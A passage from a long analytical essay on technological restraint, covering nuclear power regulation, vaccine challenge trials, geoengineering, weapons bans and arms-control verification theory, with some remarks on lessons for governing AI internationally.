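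Still, the ban on human cloning had to stop only a few eccentrics, so it didn't need to be strong. That makes cloning a weak example of restraint, even though the moral objections were sincere and the laws were real. Embryo editing is a better example because patients want it and investors are paying for the research, but the bans have faced that pressure for only a couple of years.

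## How public opposition and cautious regulators slow a technology

Unlike human cloning, nuclear power had many willing builders, but opponents and regulators still held it back in much of the rich world. Jeffrey Heninger investigated it for AI Impacts, along with solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. In all three cases, people gave up large benefits, mostly without a formal ban.

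### From local protest to expensive reactors

A nuclear power station costs a lot to build and little to run, so opponents can stop it by making construction slow and expensive. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) traces the American anti-nuclear movement to the early 1960s, when local protests forced a utility to give up a reactor planned for Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. The protests spread and produced national organisations such as Friends of the Earth. The movement never won a national ban, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Opponents of data centres now run similar local campaigns.

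Federal regulators did much more to stop new plants. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new rules to half-built plants, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. A 1971 court ruling about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland also forced regulators to revise their rules, which affected 88 reactors then being approved or built.

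Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to Heninger. Pielke, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and opened afterwards cost 2.8 times as much as earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

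Pielke's comparison comes from a 2016 study of reactor costs around the world by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, argued that the study's data were chosen selectively and criticised it for leaving out interest. Leaving out interest probably makes the American increase look too small, because a plant that takes twice as long to build accrues interest for longer before it earns anything.

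### Lost learning

Restrictions on using a technology can also slow its development, because most technologies get cheaper as people make more of them. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings cut it by about half. Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from Heninger's cases in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* and says nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970. After that, opposition and regulation reduced the number of plants and discouraged small experiments with new designs. Builders had fewer chances to learn how to make reactors cheaply and safely, so reactors stayed expensive and utilities ordered even fewer.

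But American builders did not learn much even when they were building many reactors. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) looked separately at the four most common standard designs in the United States. Costs rose for all four as companies built more of them, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. More orders alone would probably not have made American reactors cheap.

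Experience seems to have done more to hold down construction costs where the design and the rules stayed the same. South Korea settled on one design in 1984 and built it repeatedly. Pielke reports that the reactors it started in 1997 cost about half as much per unit of capacity as its first, started in 1972. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level. Liu and colleagues mainly credit Chinese-made components, some of which cost half as much as imports, but also mention stable regulation.

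### How much of the cost was regulation?

Ted Nordhaus, who co-wrote the 2016 study, argues in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that regulation raised the cost of nuclear plants. Costs jumped after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and again after Three Mile Island, and he says both jumps followed major changes in the rules. After Calvert Cliffs, licensing stopped for two years, and the plants completed under the new rules took more than two years longer and cost about 25% more. Nordhaus, who favours nuclear power, accepts that inflation and a lack of standard designs also raised costs.

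People who blame regulation for the rising cost of US nuclear plants often cite Eash-Gates and colleagues' finding that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, caused 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. But some of that engineering work was a response to new safety rules and some to poor management, and the figure doesn't separate the two. In one survey, building workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or had to wait for another crew.

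The same researchers tried to separate the causes of the rising cost of one part of the plant, the containment building around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of the increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering with construction. Safety also influenced some of the design changes behind the rest of the increase, so safety's full share is probably higher. But this building accounts for only 3–4% of the plant's cost, so we can't assume the same share for the rest of the plant.

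*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares American states and finds that those with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. General inflation in wages and materials should have affected both, so this suggests that local opposition mattered. Korzekwa goes too far in saying that safety oversight raised American nuclear construction costs tenfold, because that attributes the whole increase to oversight. Oversight was clearly one of the main causes, but nobody has shown how much of the increase it caused.

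### Accidents as warning shots

Germany's decision to give up nuclear power was openly political. Local protests against a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl in the 1970s grew into a national movement and helped create the Green Party. The Greens entered government in 1998, and the new coalition agreed to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the deadline into the 2030s. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. About 250,000 Germans protested over the following weeks, and by May the government had restored the 2022 deadline.

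*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) notes that nothing about the economics of German reactors had changed when Germany decided to close them. Germany was therefore reacting to the Fukushima accident, which it took as a warning about its own reactors. Japan's government has confirmed one death from the accident's radiation, although the evacuation killed many more people.

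Korzekwa observes that opponents still cite such events decades later, and suggests that the events may have changed people's views or may just be useful in arguments for people who already held those views. Germany's reversal within three months is good evidence that the accident changed views. But France continued to get most of its electricity from reactors, and China responded by adopting more advanced safety features and kept building. The accident had its greatest effect where there was already a large opposition movement.

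Commercial rivals can also exploit an accident. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, nuclear construction slowed sharply, especially in democracies. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that fossil-fuel companies then gave more money to American politicians, and that those who received more voted against nuclear power more often. Newspapers with more fossil-fuel advertising printed more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. These are correlations, but they make it harder to treat the whole slowdown as restraint, because some of the opponents were protecting their own markets.

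The slowdown may also have made some reactors more dangerous. Makarin and colleagues found that utilities in democracies kept old plants running past their planned retirement dates, and that such plants were more likely to have accidents.

### The price of mistaken restraint

Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the power from the German reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. In the version of their study published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by fossil fuel air pollution. AI Impacts, citing their research, gives a figure of about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The closures also reduced the risk of accidents and the amount of nuclear waste, but policymakers would have to greatly overestimate those dangers to conclude that the closures were worthwhile. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans still supported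 the phase-out.

Heninger's estimate for the United States imagines nuclear plants replacing coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Coal kills about 25 people per TWh, mainly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, so the number of deaths avoided each year would be

800 × (25 − 0.03) ≈ 20,000

This figure is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that nuclear power would have replaced all coal power, which supplied only about a fifth of American electricity by 2022. If nuclear power had replaced natural gas instead, the figure would be about 2,000. Heninger also counts $16 billion a year in savings from cheaper electricity, but this assumes that better regulation would have made nuclear power cheaper than coal, which is still disputed.

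Even the lower figures are far larger than the known death toll from nuclear power in the United States. The German deaths from coal smoke illustrate Sunstein's point that caution also carries risks.

### Lifting a ban

Several countries have recently moved back toward nuclear power. In June 2026 the Swiss parliament voted to lift a ban on new reactors that voters had approved in 2017, though the change still has to go to a national vote (Dönmez, *Swiss parliament backs lifting ban on new nuclear power plants*, 2026). In September, Italy's Senate gave final approval to a law preparing for a return to nuclear power (Associated Press, *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy*, 2026). Italians had voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011, after Fukushima. In November, voters in Taiwan chose to drop the policy under which the island had shut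 its last working reactor a year earlier (nuclear-news, *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*, 2026).

These votes show that public opposition can fade, particularly when people start to worry about energy supplies. But votes alone don't bring the industry back, so a long pause can outlast the law that caused it. Michel (2026), in *Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again*, found that no Swiss utility was planning to build a reactor. Axpo, which runs one of the country's plants, said a single company could bear the financial risk only if the government took on most of it. Michel thinks a new Swiss plant is unlikely to open before 2045.

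### Why review boards say no

In an ordinary late-stage vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who falls ill. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately expose volunteers to the disease. Challenge trials need far fewer people and take about two months. Researchers have run dozens of them, and Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* calls them indispensable to the development of R21, a malaria vaccine. But they are rare compared with ordinary trials.

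In the United States, an institutional review board has to approve research on people. Congress created this system in 1974 after a series of scandals, including one at the Willowbrook School in New York, where researchers had infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) explains why the boards are so cautious. People blame the board if it approves a study and a volunteer dies, but the scientists and their university get the credit if the study leads to a great discovery. If the board blocks a study that would have saved thousands of lives, hardly anyone notices, because nobody can identify the people who would have lived. Researchers can't appeal against a board's decision, and the board doesn't have to justify it.

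Suppose a trial has a 1% chance of killing one volunteer and a 10% chance of saving 10,000 patients. On average, it would save 1,000 lives and lose 0.01. But a board that approves the trial faces a 1% chance of scandal and has almost no chance of praise, so its members are better off refusing.

The same incentives apply to other regulators, including those who license reactors and medicines. Korzekwa is unsure whether anyone designed the incentives this way. Some imbalance is arguably reasonable, because the scientists who propose a study stand to gain from it and tend to be optimistic, while the boards exist to protect people who may not understand the risk. Willowbrook shows what can happen without such protection. But an imbalance that suits a small study of hepatitis may be far too strong in a pandemic, when many people die during each month of delay.

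### The COVID-19 estimates

In 2020 three academics, Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith, proposed using challenge trials to speed up COVID-19 vaccines (Freethink, *Volunteers were purposefully infected with COVID-19. Was it worth it?*). About 38,000 people from 166 countries volunteered. A review of earlier challenge trials, described in Reason's *It's OK To Let People Take Risks for Medical Science*, found serious adverse events in 0.2% of volunteers and no deaths. But COVID-19 was a new disease without a reliable treatment, so the risk was harder to judge. By the time British researchers infected their first volunteers in 2021, regulators had already approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

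Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have saved two months, since the main Pfizer and Moderna trials began in July 2020 and took four months. Spreading the pandemic's estimated total cost and deaths in the United States evenly over 25 months gives $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 deaths for two months. Comparing the year before vaccines became widely available with the year after gives a lower estimate. There were about 10,000 fewer deaths a month in the second year, so a vaccine two months earlier would have saved only about 20,000 people.

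Both methods assume that researchers could have been ready by July. They would first have had to grow the virus to a medical standard and find a dose that makes people only mildly ill, which Heninger says usually takes 12 to 18 months and at best about eight. If they had started in January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and taken eight months, they would have been ready in September and had results in November, the same month Pfizer and Moderna reported theirs. To save two months, researchers would have had to prepare before the pandemic or faster than Heninger's minimum.

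AI Impacts also says that faster trials might have saved millions of lives worldwide. That number assumes a more extreme plan, in which researchers would have skipped the preparation and exposed volunteers directly to sick people in March 2020. Heninger calls this very speculative, partly because companies might not have been able to make the vaccine any sooner. His case study describes the general incentives of review boards but doesn't identify a board that refused a COVID-19 vaccine trial. It explains persuasively why regulators are too cautious, but its largest numbers are weak evidence of how much harm their caution did in 2020.

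### How opponents stopped the small experiments

The most discussed form of solar geoengineering would copy large volcanic eruptions, which cool the planet by filling the stratosphere with reflective particles. Aircraft would release sulphur or a similar material about 20 kilometres up. Skeptical Science's *Revisiting the Geoengineering Question* notes that sulphur cools about 50 times as effectively there as lower down. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

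For decades most climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo, and journals published only one or two papers on it a year. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, argued in an article that researchers should take it seriously. By 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year. One eminent scientist broke the taboo, which suggests that a small research community can hold back a subject for a long time but may also change its mind quickly.

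Outdoor experiments were much harder to start. In 2012 a British team called off a plan to spray water from a balloon one kilometre up, after protests and a dispute over a patent. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release up to about two kilograms of chalk dust from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how it spread. In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups, and the project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without launching the balloon. That year a Californian city council also shut down a test of a machine that sprayed sea salt to brighten clouds, according to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024).

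Two kilograms of chalk would have had no noticeable effect on the climate. Opponents objected to what the experiment might lead to, and they could stop it by persuading one committee or council. Heninger argues that blocking outdoor tests was enough to prevent large-scale use as well, because governments won't deploy a technology without evidence that it is safe, and researchers can't collect that evidence without outdoor tests.

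Heninger's argument is only partly right. A small test like SCoPEx could show how particles clump together and react with ozone. But even a complete programme of such tests couldn't show what years of spraying would do to the Indian monsoon, which is the most worrying question. Scientists have to estimate that from computer models and past eruptions.

### Should anyone research it?

Opponents of research fear that the prospect of cheap cooling would weaken the pressure to cut emissions. In 2025, 42 experts on the polar regions and climate policy reviewed five schemes for protecting the ice. Their statement *We know enough to categorize Stratospheric Aerosol Injections (SAI)* calls the method a "dangerous distraction" from reducing greenhouse gases. Economists call this effect "moral hazard", meaning that people take more risks when something protects them from the consequences. Moral hazard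 isn't always a good reason to refuse protection. *Geoengineering*, a book excerpt by the economist Gernot Wagner, compares it to the effect of seat belts, which may encourage people to drive a little faster.

There is also no agreement on who would control the planet's temperature. Once a country started spraying, its neighbours could blame it for any drought or flood, and it would struggle to prove them wrong. Stopping could also be dangerous, because the particles fall out of the air within a year or two while carbon dioxide stays for centuries. If a war or an economic collapse interrupted the spraying after several decades, much of the warming it had hidden could return within a few years, too fast for many farmers and ecosystems to adapt. Researchers call this "termination shock". Some campaigners therefore want to prohibit the technology (Fuhr, 2017, *Governance for a Ban on Geoengineering*).

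Supporters of research answer that a desperate government might try geoengineering anyway, and would do so more safely with better knowledge. One contributor to Project Syndicate's *Let's Talk About Geoengineering* warns that avoiding research now may increase the risk of misuse later. This argument has become stronger as warming has continued. Kaufman's *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (2025) reports that scientists are becoming more open to the idea. Research makes a bad plan easier to recognise, but it also makes deployment easier, so it helps only if governments are willing to act on unfavourable findings.

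Some companies are pursuing geoengineering even though universities have held back. Make Sunsets, an American startup, has released sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits" to pay for it. Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after the company launched balloons there without permission. Stardust, a company developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025. CleanTechnica (2026) complains that such firms have no legal duty to submit to public scrutiny. Governments differ in their approach. A British government agency announced funding in 2025 for several small outdoor experiments, while Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering. No binding international treaty deals specifically with geoengineering, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) argues that existing institutions aren't fit to govern it.

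### Who would have collected the gains?

All these estimates measure what society lost, which may be far more than any decision-maker could have gained. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but Heninger puts the net benefit to a single large country at around $10 billion a year. A utility that replaces coal with nuclear power can't charge people for cleaner air. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions more by finishing two months sooner, but Korzekwa is less sure, because demand for vaccines wasn't changing that quickly and either company could have sold the doses later.

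Nuclear power and geoengineering were tempting to some extent. Cheaper electricity would have saved money directly, and governments regularly pay for benefits that nobody can sell, such as public health. But an official who turns down a public benefit gives up much less personally than a company that turns down a profit. Korzekwa expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. If so, a regulator trying to hold back AI would face companies with much more to lose.

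## Weapons that rival states forgo, and how such restraint ends

Unlike a regulator who blocks a reactor, a government that gives up a weapon has to worry that an enemy will build one and attack with it. States have still given up several kinds of weapon, mostly ones they could do without.

### Four weapons under a ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from making or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. Talks on adding them collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, three years before the treaty, when it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

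The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is much stricter. Inspectors visit military sites and chemical plants, and in 2023 they confirmed that members had destroyed the last of their declared stockpiles. The horror of gas in the First World War led to a 1925 ban on its use. But the main powers in Europe also had practical reasons not to use gas in the Second World War. It is much less effective against troops with masks, and they knew that their enemies could retaliate. The taboo gave less protection to people who couldn't retaliate. Iraq gassed Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s, and Syria's government used sarin on its own people in 2013.

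In 1995, governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The ban still allows "dazzlers", which temporarily overwhelm a person's sight, and laser range-finders.

The United States had already tried weather modification in war. From 1967 to 1972, its aircraft seeded clouds over North Vietnamese supply routes to lengthen the rainy season, though nobody could show that the flights had produced much extra rain. After the story came out, the United States and the Soviet Union drafted a convention, signed in 1977, against hostile changes to the environment with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects.

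| Weapon | Military value | Ease of checking | Stigma | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Disputed | Very hard | Strong | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| Chemical | Low against equipped troops, high against civilians | Possible with intrusive inspections | Strong, but often ignored | Conventional explosives |
| Blinding lasers | Modest | No inspections, though injuries are evidence of use | Strong | Guns, dazzlers |
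| Weather modification | Doubtful | Hard to prove who caused a storm | Moderate | Bombing |

Bans on these weapons vary greatly in how easily they can be checked, but all of the weapons have substitutes. States seem willing to accept a ban they can't check if breaking it would gain a state little. By the incentive test used earlier, most of these bans are fairly weak cases of restraint. Military value is also easier to judge in hindsight, and the Soviet government thought biological weapons were worth a very large secret programme.

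### Why most nuclear programmes stopped

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of restraint because no other weapon can replace them. Yet states have abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they have begun or considered. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

Some countries accepted an ally's protection instead of building nuclear weapons. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops from the country. The United States then warned that the alliance was at risk, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Taiwan closed its programme in 1988 under similar pressure, after one of its senior nuclear scientists defected to the United States. In both cases, the United States could offer protection as a substitute for nuclear weapons and threaten to withdraw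 it.

Guarantees don't explain every case. Sweden had no formal ally, and gave up its plans for nuclear weapons in the 1960s partly because its armed forces preferred to spend the money on conventional ones. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990, as the war in neighbouring Angola wound down and apartheid was ending. Argentina and Brazil, rivals without a powerful protector, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Other programmes were halted by force rather than by their owners' restraint. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Iraq responded by starting again in secret.

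Ukraine's experience has made promises of protection less convincing. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads left on its territory in return for assurances that Russia, the United States and Britain signed in 1994. The assurances didn't oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

Most of these cases show how a powerful country can persuade or force a weaker one to stop, but they are much less informative about two equally powerful countries. The superpowers cooperated to stop other countries from getting the bomb while building tens of thousands of warheads themselves.

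### When inspection is dangerous

An arms race leaves both sides poorer and often no safer, so they should be able to agree on the same balance of power at a lower cost. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in. They ask why states refuse to do so.

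Their answer is that an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack than keep the deal.

They turn this into a model with two states. One might arm in secret, and the other can tolerate this, build up its own forces or attack. Under a deal, the second state rewards the first for not arming and withdraws the reward if it catches the first cheating. Leaving out the discount that states apply to future gains, cheating doesn't pay if

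[*q* + *t*(1 − *q*)] × *S* ≥ *q* × *G* − *k*

Here *q* is the chance that the first state's attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, at which point everyone finds out, and *t* is the chance that the second state detects a failed attempt. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the second state can offer as a reward. *G* is what the first state would gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying.

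Suppose *q* is 10%, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. A deal then needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting a failed attempt if *G* is 50, and a two-in-three chance if *G* is 80. This fits the four banned weapons, which gain their owners little and so need little checking. It also explains why a limit of 100 warheads is easier to monitor than a limit of zero, where a few hidden bombs would matter far more.

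The two states don't need inspections if spies and satellites can meet this requirement. Otherwise the inspected state has to open up, but in the model there is a limit beyond which the inspecting side would do better by attacking or arming. A deal is possible only if the least openness that deters cheating is below the most that is safe.

One surprising result is that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, cheating would only lead to the arms race that both sides would have had without a deal.

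### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three sets of negotiations. The first concerned Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Many of the disputed visits were to Saddam Hussein's palaces or to the security office that hid weapons work and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so the inspections that would have cleared Iraq might also have helped to kill him.

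Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, and spies could see it in the dockyard. Airliners could be converted into bombers, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors in factories. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, and France might then have stopped trusting British promises to defend it.

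The Cold War provides the best evidence, because the same two rivals failed to agree on inspections and later succeeded. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections either. Negotiators then narrowed the inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

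These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but not all of that spending can be attributed to fear of inspection, since there were other obstacles to a deal. A government set on removing Saddam probably wouldn't have settled for a deal just because inspections were safe. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, offers the simpler explanation that the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it. But the Soviet Union was a rival in 1983 as well as in 1987. Better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev surely helped, though the two sides were still arguing about inspections late in the talks.

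### Weapons that look like civilian goods

The second theory concerns dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label can't explain why some weapons are easier to control than others. They ask how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian versions, and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Cheating is harder to detect when the two versions look alike. Inspections are riskier when the technology is widespread, because an inspector in a drone factory may learn about many other products and weapons.

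This gives four combinations:

- *Easy to tell apart and narrowly used.* Long-range missiles after 1970 are an example. States have the most freedom to design a deal.
- *Hard to tell apart but narrowly used.* The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so checking requires inspectors. But a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. West German officials worried in 1967 about industrial espionage by Soviet inspectors, but also saw that inspections could assure Moscow that they weren't building a bomb.
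- *Easy to tell apart but widely used.* States can limit warships and combat aircraft, but rely on spies or keep inspectors to agreed places.
- *Hard to tell apart and widely used.* This is the "dead zone", where checking needs intrusive inspections that states won't accept.

Anti-satellite weapons moved into the dead zone. In the 1960s, American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit such weapons and failed. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it couldn't verify a full ban, and that the disclosures needed to verify one might create an unacceptable risk.

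To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases. They judged that 23 strongly supported the theory, one supported it moderately and five were neutral. None of the five cases in the dead zone had a verified agreement, and only one had a treaty at all, the Biological Weapons Convention.

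This evidence is broader than a few chosen negotiations, but the test is easier to pass than it appears from the score. The same researchers classified the technologies and judged the results. For the two middle categories, they predict only "modest" prospects, which fits both success and failure. They also count motor vehicles as strong support, although their table lists no attempt to negotiate limits on them.

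The two papers, both co-written by Vaynman, explain one important success differently. The superpowers failed to freeze their long-range missiles in 1964 but agreed to limit them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets had changed, with missiles moving into underground silos while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. The satellites and the rockets changed in the same few years, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

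Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because the difference between a military and a civilian system may lie in code that nobody wants to reveal. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead, though other states would then discover a violation only after the damage was done. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) offers a more hopeful assessment of rules that rely on checking the chips used for the largest projects.

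Their argument is also mainly about limits on military uses. A ban on all AI systems above some level of ability wouldn't require anyone to distinguish military systems from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles. They would then not have needed to tell military lorries from civilian ones, but they would have had to do without lorries.

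### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the offer to a panel of experts led by Robert Oppenheimer. The panel thought that inspectors alone could never keep up with national nuclear industries. Its plan, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, would have given a United Nations agency ownership of the world's uranium and control of every dangerous plant. Only the agency could legally have done such work, so anyone else caught doing it would have been breaking the rules, whatever purpose they claimed.

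The agency would have spread its plants among many countries so that no single country could seize them all if the system collapsed. The panel also hoped to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but making such fuel turned out to be impossible. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

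President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and an end to the great powers' veto in such cases. He warned that a country seizing one of the agency's plants might have a bomb within a year. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.

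The order of the steps was a serious problem. The plan began with a survey of uranium, including Soviet uranium, while the Americans kept their bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium reserves and the secrecy of its research, and would have to reveal both first. The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order, requiring the United States to destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. It also left each country to punish its own violators and kept the veto.

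In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice defeated it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of warheads in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Baruch's stand on the veto probably made little difference. Critics pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and no vote could change that. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough problems to make it fail. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and didn't want foreign inspectors. Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely, though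 they doubted that a deal was possible or even desirable. Many American officials expected the American monopoly on the bomb to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the good uranium ore to catch up soon.

### What writers on AI take from 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe find it somewhat encouraging that a frightening new technology made politicians take seriously a proposal that would have looked absurd a few years earlier. But they doubt that better-informed policymaking would have saved the proposal, because neither side could find an order of steps that kept both of them safe. They also list differences that could make agreement on AI easier or harder. Today's great powers know more about each other and have less opposed economic systems, but private companies build most AI, and it is harder to monitor from outside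 than nuclear tests.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI and finds that most writers treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead. They contrast such schemes with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers backed once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive the idea of international control, though they accept that it would take a great deal of power away from governments.

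*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity, and that agreements should make giving it up politically easier. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a post on the blog Signore Galilei, suggests that targeted enforcement may be more achievable than one powerful monopoly.

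The point about a lead seems the most useful, because it explains when and why talks are likely to fail. The state that is ahead sees little reason to stop, and the state that is behind suspects that any freeze is meant to keep it there. We can't conclude from one failure that international control is impossible, particularly when Stalin was one of the negotiators. But waiting until the rivals are equal also has a drawback, because by the time the superpowers agreed to limit their missiles, each could destroy the other many times over.

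### Cheating in secret

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention with a programme that included Biopreparat and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it.

The outside world learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to visit each other's sites, but Russia wouldn't open its military laboratories, and the visits soon stopped. The American government still judges that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

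Both theories would roughly predict this, since equipment for growing vaccines can also grow anthrax and the treaty provided no inspectors. But the United States didn't restart its own programme when it learned the truth, because it still thought it was safer without germ weapons. Restraint that depends on a rival's good behaviour would be much more fragile.

Inspections under the INF Treaty stopped in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, and the treaty ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew.

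### Revived projects and open withdrawal

From 1957 to 1964 the United States worked on a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor, which could have flown for days at low altitude. Engineers ran the engine on the ground in Nevada. The missile would have spread radiation along its path, and nobody had a safe way to test it in flight. The United States cancelled it partly because of these dangers and partly because ordinary long-range missiles could do the job better by 1964.

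Russia revived the idea. In 2018 Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik and presented it as an answer to American missile defences. An explosion linked to the project killed five Russian nuclear specialists in 2019. In October 2025 Russia said the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, and Putin ordered preparations to deploy it.

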